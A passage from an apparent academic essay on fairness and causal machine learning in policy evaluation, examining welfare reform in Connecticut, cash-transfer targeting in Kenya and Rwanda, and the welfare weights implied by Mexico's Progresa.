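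Zezulka and Genin (2024) take a similar position. They say that policies and their effects are just or unjust, and that a "fair" predictor can support an unjust policy. For example, an employment office could use the same prediction of long-term unemployment to give training to the people most at risk, or to deny it to them as hopeless cases. Zezulka and Genin want the designers of such systems to forecast how inequality will change after deployment, although they do not claim there is one correct measure of inequality.

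Standards of this kind assess what happens to people, so an unjust minister cannot meet them just by being well informed. An auditor can apply them easily to an algorithm that assigns places, because Δw(x) can be read from its code. When a model only informs an official, the auditor has to find out how the official would have decided without it. The audit also needs good causal evidence. Kasy and Abebe estimated effects with a causal forest, and if the forest had masked the effect on a small group, their verdict on inequality would have been wrong. Auditors therefore also need a model that is fair in Rehill and Biddle's sense.

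The two approaches largely agree when the decision-maker's objective and the measure of inequality are the same, as in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021). They differ when the decision-maker has another objective. Suppose the minister reads the $0 correctly, adopts the reform anyway, and the majority's income rises by $1,000 relative to the minority's. An auditor who had chosen that difference as the measure would record a worse outcome, but Rehill and Biddle would call the model fair and hold the minister responsible.

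## Welfare reform in Connecticut: what an average effect hides

In 1996 Connecticut began a welfare reform that raised some poor families' incomes and lowered others'. Federal law required states that departed from the national welfare rules to evaluate the results, so Connecticut hired the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC) to run an experiment. Between January 1996 and February 1997, MDRC randomly assigned 4,803 single parents who were receiving or applying for welfare in New Haven and Manchester, placing 2,396 in the new programme, Jobs First, and 2,407 in the old one, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). State records show their earnings and benefits over the next four years.

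*What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006) used these records to compare the reform's average effect with its effects at different levels of earnings and income. Jobs First suited this comparison because its rules gave some women a reason to work more and others a reason to work less, and such opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

### Incentives at different levels of earnings

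Both programmes paid a family of three at most $543 a month in 2001. AFDC ignored the first $120 of monthly earnings ($90 after the first year). Above that, it cut the benefit by $2 for every $3 earned, and after four months by $1 for every $1. In practice, delays and other allowances made these cuts smaller. Jobs First ignored all earnings up to the federal poverty line, a rule known as an earnings disregard, and stopped the benefit once earnings exceeded that line.

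Suppose the poverty line for a mother of two is $1,138 a month and she earns $1,200. She gets no benefit. If she works a little less and earns $1,138, Jobs First pays her $543 and she has $1,681 to live on, leaving aside taxes and food stamps. Bitler and colleagues worked through the incentives in this way for women at every level of earnings:

| Earnings under AFDC | What Jobs First changes | Predicted effect on earnings | Predicted effect on income |
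|---|---|---|---|
| None | Work pays more | None or up | None or up |
| Low, with some AFDC benefit | Earnings no longer reduce the benefit | Up | Up |
| Too high for AFDC, but below the poverty line | She gets the full benefit | Down | Up |
| Just above the poverty line | She can get the benefit by earning slightly less | Down | Up |
| Far above the poverty line | She can get the benefit only by earning much less | None or down | None or down |

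The predictions assume that women can choose their hours. They also hold only until the time limit, because Jobs First stopped paying benefits after 21 months, whereas AFDC had no limit. Caseworkers could grant exemptions and six-month extensions, but about 29% of the Jobs First group reached the limit within the first 21 months of the study. After reaching the limit, women who would still have been on AFDC could lose more in benefits than they gained in earnings.

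### Average effects and quantile effects

In the first seven quarters, before anyone could reach the time limit on benefits, Jobs First raised average earnings by $82 a quarter from a base of $1,113, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average income, counting earnings, welfare and food stamps, rose by $294 from a base of $2,450. In the remaining nine quarters, average income was only $14 higher under Jobs First than under AFDC, which could also easily be due to chance. An official who saw only the $14 could reasonably have concluded that the reform made little difference to incomes in the long run.

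Bitler and colleagues then calculated quantile effects. A quantile is the level below which a given share of a group falls, so the 0.3 quantile, or 30th percentile, of income is the level that separates the poorest 30% from the rest. The quantile effect is the difference between the same quantile in the two groups:

Δ(q) = y₁(q) − y₀(q)

Here y₁(q) is the quantile under Jobs First and y₀(q) is the quantile under AFDC. The quantile effect at q = 0.5 is the difference between the two medians. The table gives dollars per quarter and counts each woman's quarters separately.

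| Percentile | Effect on earnings, quarters 1–7 | AFDC income, quarters 8–16 | Jobs First income, quarters 8–16 | Effect on income, quarters 8–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20th | 0 | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| 30th | 0 | 1,300 | 1,000 | −300 |
| 40th | 0 | 1,900 | 1,800 | −100 |
| 50th | +100 | 2,350 | 2,400 | +50 |
| 60th | +500 | 2,850 | 3,050 | +200 |
| 70th | +300 | 3,500 | 3,800 | +300 |
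| 80th | +300 | 4,500 | 4,650 | +150 |
| 90th | −200 | 5,900 | 5,900 | 0 |

The early earnings effects follow the predicted pattern, with no change at the bottom, gains in the middle and losses near the top. The evidence for the losses is fairly weak. Earnings were lower under Jobs First from the 88th to the 97th percentile, but only the difference at the 92nd was statistically significant by itself.

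The later income effects matter more for a judgement about fairness. The $14 average combines losses in the poorer half of the distribution with gains in the richer half, and at the 30th percentile the loss is almost a quarter of income. Bitler and colleagues estimated 97 quantile effects for this period, of which ten were significantly negative and 25 significantly positive. The income figures come from state records, which omit undeclared work and help from relatives and show no income at all in about 15% of quarters. Some of the women without recorded income had probably left the state, but dropping the quarters after a woman's last recorded income barely changed the results above the bottom of the distribution.

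### Why a quantile effect is not the effect on a person

The table compares the income distributions of the two groups, so it does not show how much any particular woman gained or lost. The 30th percentile is $300 a quarter lower under Jobs First, but the women at that percentile may be quite different from those at the 30th percentile under AFDC. Suppose three women would have incomes of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 under AFDC, and $3,000, $1,000 and $2,000, respectively, under Jobs First. The list of incomes is the same, so every quantile effect is zero, and so is the average effect. Yet the first woman gains $2,000 and the other two lose $1,000 each.

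A negative quantile effect means that the policy made somebody worse off, because otherwise no percentile could fall. So unless the negative effects after the time limit were due to sampling error, Jobs First lowered some women's incomes in that period. The quantile effects do not show which women lost income or how many. Bitler and colleagues add that if the number of losers was as small as the data allow, their individual losses must have been especially large.

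### Whether group averages would have revealed the pattern

An official who worries about hidden losers will usually ask for the average effect in each of several groups. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2014), in *Can Variation in Subgroups' Average Treatment Effects Explain Treatment Effect Heterogeneity?*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2017, tested whether this would have been enough. They calculated group effects on quarterly earnings in the first seven quarters:

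| Group | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | +$105 | −$16 to $225 |
| High-school diploma or more | +$42 | −$77 to $161 |
| Never married | +$36 | −$65 to $137 |
| Ever married | +$88 | −$86 to $262 |
| No earnings seven quarters before the study | +$157 | $70 to $243 |
| Low earnings seven quarters before | +$35 | −$157 to $227 |
| High earnings seven quarters before | −$361 | −$711 to −$12 |

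Grouping women by education or marital status shows almost nothing about how the effects varied. The effects are positive in every group, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Grouping women by past earnings shows much more, although ordinary household surveys rarely record them. Past earnings help predict what a woman's situation would have been under AFDC, and therefore which incentive she faced.

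To test whether group averages explained the whole pattern, the researchers added to each AFDC woman's actual earnings the average effect for her group. If Jobs First had affected everyone in a group equally, these adjusted earnings would have matched those of the Jobs First women, but they were far off. One reason is that women earned nothing in 55% of quarters under AFDC and 48% under Jobs First, and adding the average effect turned the AFDC zeros into other amounts.

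The researchers then made the comparison more favorable to group averages by fixing the share of zeros at its true value and letting the effects vary by quarter. The predictions matched better but still understated both the gains in the middle and the losses at the top. When the researchers grouped people by one characteristic at a time, statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal effects within groups for all six characteristics, including past earnings. When they grouped people by pairs of characteristics, the tests rejected it for six of the 15 pairs at the 5% level. Most of the pairs for which the tests did not reject it included past earnings, but the correction for running dozens of tests at once also made rejection harder.

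The −$361 measures the change in earnings, not in total income. A woman who works fewer hours because Jobs First now pays her a benefit earns less, but her income may have risen, and she has more time. A woman who loses her benefit at the time limit and can't replace it with wages has less income. An official who treated every fall in earnings as harm would therefore misjudge the reform, even with perfect estimates.

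### What causal machine learning recovered

Strittmatter (2018), in *What Is the Value Added by Using Causal Machine Learning Methods*, reanalysed the first seven quarters to see whether newer methods could find the predicted pattern in estimated individual effects. He gave his models two, 13 or 68 characteristics. The largest set included ethnicity, marital status, housing, and detailed histories of work and welfare. He then looked at the AFDC women, whose earnings without the reform are known, and checked the signs of their estimates against three predictions:

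- For women with no earnings, some effects should be positive and none negative.
- For women earning less than the poverty line, there should be both positive and negative effects.
- For women earning more than the poverty line, some effects should be negative and none positive.

| Method | Positive estimates, no earnings | Positive estimates, below the line | Positive estimates, above the line |
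|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by hand, 2 characteristics | 90% | 79% | 56% |
| Random forest, 2 characteristics | 91% | 79% | 58% |
| Single tree, 68 characteristics | 67% | 51% | 29% |
| Random forest, 68 characteristics | 94% | 71% | 15% |
| Causal forest, 68 characteristics | 93% | 74% | 25% |

Allowing for sampling error, only the two forests that used 68 characteristics agreed with all three predictions. Letting a computer choose the groups did not help when it had only two characteristics. A single tree with all 68 also failed, because it estimated negative effects for a third of the women with no earnings. The improvement came from combining many characteristics with averaging over many trees.

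Even the best forests estimated negative effects for 6% or 7% of the women who earned nothing under AFDC. The reform could not have lowered these women's earnings, but their estimates can still be negative because each one also averages in women with similar records who did have earnings to lose.

The forests also did not reproduce part of what the quantile effects had shown. When Strittmatter added the estimated effects to AFDC women's earnings, the resulting distribution lacked the large block of zeros in the real one, and the two also differed significantly among positive earnings. He concludes that the two kinds of estimate carry different information, with estimated individual effects more useful for deciding who should enter a programme and quantile effects more useful for studying inequality.

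A more serious problem for an official is that Strittmatter relied on economic theory to identify the successful model. Across the six combinations of method and characteristics in the main analysis, the share of positive estimates in the whole sample ran from 53% to 88%. He could prefer the forest with 75% because he knew what the answer should look like. Most policies come without such precise predictions, so an official would have little basis for choosing among the models. The 75% is also the share of estimates that were positive, not the share of women who gained, though official evaluations sometimes make claims of that kind.

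### Matching information to value judgements

Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, observed that many questions about who benefits from a programme require the distribution of its effects. An official could judge Jobs First by any of three standards, each of which needs different information:

| What the official cares about | Information needed | Jobs First, quarters 8–16 |
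|---|---|---|
| Total gain | The average effect, and the cost | Average income up by $14, possibly by chance |
| The worst off | The distribution of incomes with the policy, and the distribution without it | 30th percentile down by $300 |
| People the policy makes worse off | The joint distribution: each person's income both with and without the policy | Some women lost, but their number is unknown |

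In Rehill and Biddle's terms, a report that gave only the $14, the cost and the margin of error would be fair to an official who wants to raise total income, but unfair to one who puts the poorest first. The second official needs only the separate distributions of income under the two programs, which any experiment supplies. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2003) applied welfare functions, which convert a distribution of incomes into one score, in the working-paper version of their article. They found that the ranking of Jobs First and AFDC depended on how much the official disliked inequality, how the official valued earnings relative to benefits, and whether the calculation included Jobs First's higher cost.

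Whether an official should consider who loses from a reform, as well as the resulting distribution of income, is a question of values. In the example of the three women, incomes are as unequal after the reform as before, so someone who judges policies by the resulting distribution has no reason to object. But two of the women each lost $1,000. Someone who thinks a government needs a special justification for making people worse off, or owes them compensation, would object to both losses, and no experiment can fully answer that objection.

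### Bounds on the share harmed

Suppose 60% of people would work with a programme and 50% without it. Every person belongs to one of four types, and the researcher never sees which. The two columns on the right are both consistent with the percentages:

| Type of person | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Works either way | 50% | 10% |
| Works only with the programme (gains) | 10% | 50% |
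| Works only without the programme (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Works neither way | 40% | 0% |

In each column, 60% work with the programme and 50% without it. The harmed share cannot exceed 40%, because everyone whom the programme harms is out of work with the programme, and only 40% are. In general, if p₁ is the share who work with the programme and p₀ the share who work without it,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

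A larger experiment would measure the 60% and the 50% more precisely, but the range would remain. The range for Jobs First is very wide. In the first seven quarters, women had earnings in 51.9% of quarters under Jobs First and 44.2% under AFDC. The share of quarters in which a woman would have had earnings under AFDC but not under Jobs First could be anything from 0% to 44.2%. Heckman and colleagues likewise found that classical inequalities of this kind do little to narrow down the distribution of effects.

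Assumptions can narrow the range. In *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) analysed an experiment with adult women and found that plausible distributions of effects required a strong positive link between outcomes with and without the programme. The women who did well with it had to be mostly those who would have done well anyway. But in the example above, the strongest possible link implies that nobody was harmed, so that conclusion would come from the assumption rather than the data. Economic theory can provide better-supported assumptions where it applies. Patrick Kline and Melissa Tartari used it to bound responses to Jobs First. As Strittmatter reports, they concluded that between 20% and 100% of the women who would have been off welfare under AFDC worked less under Jobs First.

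Recorded characteristics can also help, without any assumption about how a person's two outcomes are linked. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the narrowest bounds that the data can support. The method applies the inequality separately to people with each set of characteristics x and then averages the results:

lower bound = E[max(0, p₀(X) − p₁(X))]

upper bound = E[min(p₀(X), 1 − p₁(X))]

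Suppose that half of the people in the example have worked recently and half have not:

| Group | Work with the programme | Work without it | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked recently | 80% | 90% | 10% to 20% |
| Have not worked recently | 40% | 10% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone | 60% | 50% | 5% to 15% |

Adding one characteristic has cut the range from 40 percentage points to ten. It also shows that the programme harms at least 5% of people, which could not be determined from the overall percentages. The range narrows only if the added characteristics help predict who works. If both groups had rates of 60% and 50%, the range would still be 0% to 40%.

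Machine learning can estimate the p₁(x) and p₀(x) that the formulas need, but chance errors in the estimates would make some groups appear harmed when they are not. Kallus therefore designed an estimation method whose bounds remain valid, though wider than necessary, even when most of the supporting models are wrong. He applied it to career counselling for unemployed people in France. In an earlier study of job displacement, published in 2021, Brantly Callaway derived bounds on the distribution of effects from panel data, which follow the same people over time.

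The uncertainty remains even with better targeting. Based on the last table, an official could offer the programme only to people who have not worked recently, so that each group gets the option with the better average result. By Kallus's formula, up to 10% of people could still be out of work under this rule but would have had a job under the other option.

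## Cash transfers in Kenya: the poorest or those who gain most

Anti-poverty programmes rarely have enough money for everyone who needs it, so officials usually pick the poorest households they can identify. That makes sense if a transfer helps each household about equally, but it may not if the poorest gain least. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied this possible conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who gain most in rural Kenya, using causal forests to predict who would gain.

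The money came from GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone. The researchers used a lottery to choose which of 653 villages in Siaya County would receive transfers. In the chosen villages, GiveDirectly enrolled every household with a thatched roof instead of a metal one, a rough test of poverty that 35% to 40% of households met. Each enrolled household received about $1,000 in three instalments over eight months, equal to three quarters of an average household's yearly spending. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, which the researchers surveyed before the transfers and again 9 to 31 months after the payments were due to start.

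Paul Niehaus, one of the five researchers, co-founded GiveDirectly, was its president from 2012 to 2017 and sat on its board when the working paper came out in 2022. He had an obvious interest in the transfers looking effective, but less interest in which households looked best to target. The team also limited its own discretion over the targeting analysis by filing a plan for it before estimating these effects (Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues 2017, *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*). They later departed from the plan by choosing the models' input characteristics by hand, because the planned procedure was not well defined. A data-driven choice gave similar results.

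### Two predictions for each household

The models used 16 characteristics of the kind that aid programmes can check, such as household size, children's ages, major assets and employment. From these, a random forest predicted how much each person in the household would have without a transfer, and a causal forest predicted how much the household would gain from one:

deprivation: E[Y(0)/n | X = x]

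impact: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y is an outcome such as consumption, and n is the number of people in the household. Both predictions are averages over the period the surveys covered, because a household's circumstances change from month to month.

The researchers then sorted the households twice, once to find the most deprived half and once to find the half with the largest predicted gains. A household could fall into both halves or neither. No household's own outcome influenced the models that sorted it. The table shows the observed results for each half, from the working-paper version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022). The levels are per person, without a transfer, and relative to the average eligible household.

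| Outcome | Level in the most deprived half | Level in the most affected half | Extra gain in the most affected half, as a share of the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 31% below average | 25% above average | 51% |
| Assets | 75% below average | 58% above average | 19% |
| Income | 43% below average | 9% above average | 18% |

People in the most deprived half consumed 45% less than people in the most affected half, but the effect of a transfer on household consumption was 64% larger in the most affected half. An official with money for half the households therefore had to choose between the poorest and those who would gain most.

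Household size was by far the most important predictor of both deprivation and impact. Larger households were better off without a transfer and gained more from one, perhaps because a family with several working adults can spare one for a risky venture. The most deprived households were more likely to have a young or an old head. The most affected households were more likely to have taken out a loan in the past year and to have been refused one, which suggests that some had profitable plans they couldn't finance.

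Because household size matters so much, the results depend on whether gains are counted per household or per person. Counted per household, a household of eight that gains $400 is more affected than a household of two that gains $200, even though it gains $50 per person and the smaller one gains $100. The household total is the better measure of what a transfer achieves, since every household got the same sum. But one of the planned outcomes, an index of how often people skipped meals or otherwise lacked food, behaves like a per-person measure. The poorest half and the most affected half gained equally on this index, but the most affected half gained roughly twice as much in total household food consumption. An official who saw only the index would have concluded that helping the poorest did not conflict with helping those who gain most.

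### How firm the finding is

An earlier analysis of the same experiment compared effects across characteristics chosen in advance, such as age, sex and education. It generally found no significant differences, but it had only moderate power to detect them. Garlick, Walker and Orkin (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Effects of Poverty-Alleviating Interventions*, studied another Kenyan experiment, with 8,300 women in 415 villages, some of whom received cash. Using causal forests and simpler comparisons, they found no evidence that the effects varied with the women's demographic, psychological or economic characteristics. If effects really are much the same for everyone, targeting the poorest does not reduce the total gain.

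There is some reason to think the variation in Siaya was not just noise. Chance errors would usually make households with unusually low recorded consumption look both poorer and more responsive to cash. But in the forest's estimates, less deprived households gained more.

Spillovers are a harder problem. Each dollar transferred added about $2.50 to local economic activity. A shopkeeper's household might therefore have gained mainly because its neighbours had money to spend, in which case sending the shopkeeper more cash would achieve little. Haushofer and colleagues repeated their analysis on ineligible households and found no reliable pattern in who benefited from other people's transfers. However, this group was only about half as large, and the researchers acknowledge that the test is indirect.

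### From gains to welfare

An official choosing between the poorest households and those who gain most has to decide how much a gain to a poor household is worth compared with a larger gain to a better-off one. Economists express that judgement as a social welfare function. A common form adds up W(y) over all people, where y is a person's consumption. If W(y) = y, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. If W flattens as y rises, a dollar counts for less the more a person already consumes.

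Suppose there is money for one transfer and two households of equal size could receive it. Household A consumes $100 a month and would gain $20. Household B consumes $200 a month and would gain $60. The value of helping a household is

W(consumption with the transfer) − W(consumption without it)

| Welfare function | Value of helping A | Value of helping B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption itself, y | 120 − 100 = 20 | 260 − 200 = 60 | B |
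| Logarithm, ln y | ln 120 − ln 100 = 0.182 | ln 260 − ln 200 = 0.262 | B |
| Minus one over consumption, −1/y | 1/100 − 1/120 = 0.00167 | 1/200 − 1/260 = 0.00115 | A |

Values are comparable within a row but not between rows. The logarithm measures gains in proportion to what a household has, so B's 30% gain counts for more than A's 20%. It gives A's first extra dollar twice the weight of B's, which is too little to make up for a gain only a third as large. With minus one over consumption, A's first extra dollar has four times the weight of B's, which is enough to put A ahead.

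Both curves belong to the family W(y) = y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where a higher ρ means more concern for the poor. The logarithm is the case ρ = 1, and minus one over consumption is the case ρ = 2. The choice switches from B to A as ρ rises past about 1.5. Improving the causal forest could not settle whether an official should use a ρ above or below 1.5, because all three rows use the same estimates.

### What a planner would choose in Kenya

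Haushofer and colleagues used a different curve for the Kenyan data, partly because a few of their predicted values were negative and have no logarithm:

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy))/α

At α = 0 only total gains matter, and a higher α gives more priority to the poor. Economists also use this formula to describe a person's attitude to risk. Someone with α = 0 would value a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing the same as a certain $50. At α = 0.015, the highest value in the study, the equivalent sum is $33. Attitudes to risk are relevant to inequality because someone who did not yet know which household they would belong to would choose between policies much as a gambler chooses between bets.

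The researchers first made the planner choose between the poorest half of the households and the most affected half. The planner preferred the most affected half until α was high enough to lower the certain sum to $36 for consumption and income, or $38 for assets. People in a Nairobi laboratory experiment had an average α of about 0.001, which corresponds to a certain sum of roughly $49.

They then let the planner pick any households. Even at α = 0.015, 64% of the transfers aimed at raising consumption went to households outside the most deprived half, as did 49% of those aimed at raising assets and 41% of those aimed at raising income. The published article concludes that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

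How extreme they need to be depends on what they are compared with. Using people's caution with their own money to judge how much a government should care about inequality is itself a value judgement. An official who gives absolute priority to the worst off would reject every α in the study's range, and the estimates are no reason to call that official mistaken.

The study does give such an official the information to disagree, because it reports deprivation and impact separately. Some methods go straight from the data to the rule that maximises a given welfare function. Haushofer and colleagues avoided them because they obscure the conflict between the two aims, although they can make more efficient use of the data. Under Rehill and Biddle's definition this matters a good deal: an official who received only the final rule for α = 0.001 could not work out what another value judgement would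 recommend. (The calculation can also run backwards, from who received a programme to the values that would justify it, as in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022).)

### How simpler models misjudged who gains

In the Connecticut study, Strittmatter relied on economic theory to tell good models from bad ones. The researchers in the Kenya study could check their models' predictions for a chosen group against the effect the experiment measured for that group.

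The researchers compared the causal forest with two older methods. Ordinary regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of characteristics, and LASSO does the same but shrinks the weights and drops characteristics that add little. Each method picked the best households for a planner with α = 0.001 who cared about consumption. LASSO predicted that its chosen group would gain 53% more than the forest's group, and ordinary regression predicted 151% more. Both groups actually gained 20% less than the forest's group. They were somewhat poorer than the forest's group, but by less than the two methods had predicted.

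The researchers suggest that one reason is that they had to use regression and LASSO indirectly, predicting consumption with and without a transfer and subtracting. Any error in the prediction without a transfer then affects both how poor a household looks and how much it seems to gain. Suppose household A would truly consume $100 without the transfer and $120 with it, but the model predicts $80 without it because similar untreated households in the sample happened to have a bad year. A now looks poorer than it is, and its gain looks like $40 instead of $20. An official using the logarithm would choose A over B, by 0.405 to 0.262, although the true figures favour B.

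So the choice of model can change a distributive conclusion even when the data and the values stay the same. An official relying on ordinary regression in Siaya would have believed that the programme could reach very poor households and still achieve very large gains, and might have expanded it instead of funding something better. The mistake would have been hard to notice, because few people would question a finding that the neediest households gain the most.

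A causal forest can make such errors. Haushofer and colleagues tried two sets of settings for theirs and kept the set whose predictions came closer to the results observed in the experiment.

### When a policy has several goals

In Kenya, the same households tended to gain on every financial measure, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 between the predicted effects on consumption, assets and income. An official could therefore choose mostly the same households to raise all three. Evidence from Rwanda suggests this will not always be true.

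In an experiment covering 248 villages, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2021, *Cash versus Kind*) compared cash from GiveDirectly with Gikuriro, a child-nutrition programme that taught families about diet, farming, saving and hygiene. They used a causal forest to estimate, separately for consumption, wealth, variety of diet and child growth, which households would do better with cash than with the programme. The correlation between the estimated effects on any two outcomes was between -0.3 and 0.3. Households with larger gains in wealth tended to have smaller gains in consumption, as one would expect when a family can either save money or spend it.

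This limits how much an official can achieve by matching households to the kind of help that suits them. McIntosh and Zeitlin measured the benefit in standard deviations, which reflect how much an outcome varies between households. Matching for one outcome at a time raised wealth by 5.7% of a standard deviation, variety of diet by 8.6%, child growth by 10.3%, and consumption by a smaller amount. Matching for the average of all four outcomes raised that average by only 2.9%, less than half of what would have been possible if each household's best option for one outcome had also been its best for the others.

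These figures describe the difference between two kinds of help, not the gain from cash itself, so they do not contradict the Kenyan correlations. The links could also be weak partly because of noise, since imprecise estimates correlate less than the true effects. The revised *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) reports very little evidence that effects varied between subgroups.

Policymakers may therefore learn little about who would gain in health or nutrition from an evaluation that estimates only gains in consumption. A minister who cares mainly about child growth needs separate estimates for it, and one who cares about both consumption and child growth has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

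### Building a poverty goal into the rule

A different approach is to state the goal first and have a computer find the transfer rule that best meets it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) does this with household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. The rule sets each household's payment t(x) based on its recorded characteristics x, and payments can differ in size.

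The choice of goal again determines who receives money. If an official wants to reduce the poverty rate, the share of people below the poverty line, the cheapest way is to help those just beneath it. A dollar given to someone who is one dollar short lifts that person out of poverty, while a dollar given to someone twenty dollars short leaves the rate unchanged. The paper's preferred goal is to reduce the poverty gap, which measures how far people fall short:

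poverty gap = E[max(0, c − Y − t(X))] / c

where c is the poverty line and Y is consumption before the transfer.

Officials cannot see Y for every household, so they rely on the probability that each kind of household is poor. If 90% of households with mud floors are below the line, compared with 50% of households with cement floors, a small payment to every mud-floor household closes the gap by about 90 cents per dollar, because 10 cents go to people who are not poor. The same payment to cement-floor households closes it by 50 cents. The best rule therefore pays mud-floor households first, until their poverty rate falls to 50%, and then divides the money so that the two groups' rates fall together. The paper proves that a rule of this kind never gives poorer groups less of any additional money than richer groups.

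Reducing extreme poverty in the 34 countries from 13% to 1% in this way would cost an estimated $211 billion a year, about a fifth of the cost of paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line. The choice between the poverty gap and the logarithm mattered little, because rules that minimised the gap raised average log consumption by only 1% less than rules designed to maximise that average.

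That agreement does not resolve the Kenyan conflict, because the paper does not estimate treatment effects. It assumes that each dollar transferred adds a dollar to what any household could consume. If households A and B both gained $20 and A was poorer, every curve that gives priority to the poor would rank A first. The paper suggests that future work could combine its method with estimates of who gains most. The rule would then also need a value judgement about how to weigh a household's gain against its poverty.

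### Why a low effect is not a weak claim to help

So far we have taken the size of each household's gain as given and considered how much that gain should count. But the size of the gain depends partly on the household's circumstances, some of which may be part of what makes it badly off.

In Rehill and Biddle's example of mobile-money payments in Niger, people in remote areas with little or no signal would have had unreliable access to their money, or would have lost time collecting it as cash. Their isolation, itself a deprivation, would have reduced the benefit of payments meant to relieve another, their lack of money.

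Something similar may have happened in Kenya, where households headed by widows, and those with few or no working-age adults, appear to have gained less in consumption, assets and income from the cash. Haushofer and colleagues warn that sending money to the households that gain most could deepen existing inequalities, particularly where discrimination keeps women or minorities from using it as profitably as others. Their welfare function cannot account for this concern because it gives a small gain the same value whether the cause is old age, bad luck or an employer who refuses to hire members of a minority.

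A policy's effect depends on how it is delivered, so a different design can change it. Suppose household A would gain $20 because collecting the money takes days of travel, and that paying an agent to bring it would raise the gain to $40. On the logarithmic measure, B's gain was originally larger than A's (0.262 against 0.182). With delivery, A's gain is larger (0.336 against 0.262), leaving aside the agent's fee. An official who read the original estimate as a measure of how much A deserved help might not have looked for the travel problem.

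Effects still matter to justice. When money is limited, giving a transfer to a family that gains almost nothing from it means another family goes without. Haushofer and colleagues give the example of teaching business skills to people who are unable to run a business, which would waste the money without helping them. An official who ignores estimated effects out of concern for the poor may therefore fail to help them.

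Whether a low estimated gain justifies leaving someone out of a programme depends on what the official offers them instead. Rehill and Biddle distinguish between offering people a different programme that serves them better and refusing them, on grounds of cost, a programme that helps them a little. Haushofer and colleagues similarly suggest that a government could give cash to the households that can do most with it while working to remove the barriers that hold the poorest back. This would answer the objection only if a programme to remove those barriers existed and had its own budget. Otherwise, the households with the smallest gains would receive less.

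## Mexico's Progresa: reading a programme's values from who received it

The researchers in the Kenyan study started from a social welfare function and worked out which households a planner should help. Most governments never write such a function down. They publish a list of recipients, or a score that produces one, and outsiders have to guess why some people get priority.

In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimate how much each household gains from a programme, then work out which values would justify the government's ranking of households. Their example is Progresa, a cash-transfer programme that Mexico began in 1997. Its poverty score gave indigenous households much higher priority than otherwise similar ones. Indigenous households also gained more from the money, so their higher priority does not by itself show favouritism.

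### From a ranking to weights

Suppose an indigenous household would gain 30 pesos a month from a transfer and a non-indigenous household would gain 20, and the government serves the indigenous household first. Let the non-indigenous household's welfare weight be 1 and the indigenous household's weight be w. If the government cares only about weighted gains, its choice implies

w × 30 > 1 × 20

so w can be anything above 0.67. The government may favour the indigenous household, treat the two alike, or count each peso the indigenous household gains as worth only three quarters of a peso.

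Suppose the government also serves a second non-indigenous household, which would gain 25 pesos, before the indigenous one. Then w × 30 must be less than 25, which narrows w to between 0.67 and 0.83. The indigenous household therefore has a lower weight than the non-indigenous households, even though it comes before the one that would gain 20 pesos.

This works only because the two non-indigenous households have the same weight but gain different amounts. If the weight could depend on everything that predicts a household's gain, weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues therefore have to assume that some characteristics affect gains but not weights. For Progresa they chose the number of household members in each age and sex group, such as women aged 20 to 34. Analysts who can't defend such an assumption can fix some of the values in advance, for instance by giving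 every household the same weight, and solve for the rest.

The full model allows for several outcomes at once:

Sᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (Σⱼ bⱼ × Δvᵢⱼ + a)

Sᵢ is the value of helping household i, and w(xᵢ) is its welfare weight, which depends on characteristics such as income and ethnicity. Δvᵢⱼ is the estimated effect on outcome j for similar households, and bⱼ is the outcome weight, or how much a gain in that outcome counts. The constant a is the value of giving a household the transfer regardless of what happens to the measured outcomes. The researchers set a to 1, so the outcome weights are relative to that value.

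No set of weights reproduces a real ranking exactly, so the model allows for random error. For any two households i and k,

P(i ranks above k) = e^Sᵢ / (e^Sᵢ + e^Sₖ)

Two households of equal value each have a 50% chance of ranking first, but if one household's value is one unit higher, its chance rises to 73%. The researchers then search for the weights that make the actual ranking most likely.

### The Progresa data

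Progresa paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, on condition that they kept up school attendance and visits to the doctor. Roughly 99% of enrolled households met the conditions. A lottery put 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation into the programme in 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until 2000.

Within each village, a household's poverty score determined whether it was eligible. Officials first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person. They then used a statistical formula to approximate that classification from characteristics such as housing, occupation and family structure. Village meetings reviewed the resulting lists.

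Björkegren and colleagues study 7,767 households with at least one child aged five or under and another aged six to 16. They used data from the eligible households to estimate Progresa's effects on three outcomes, then used those estimates to predict gains for the rest. On average, Progresa raised consumption per person by about 16% and cut sick days by 0.165 per young child. It had no detectable effect on missed school days. The main estimates come from ordinary regression, and causal forests gave similar results.

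Each figure in the table below is a welfare weight relative to a household that is otherwise the same, converted from the paper's logarithms. The middle column shows the weights under the assumption that all households gain equally.

| Compared with a similar household | Implied weight if gains are equal | Implied weight given estimated gains (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 (0.80 to 0.96) |
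| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) |
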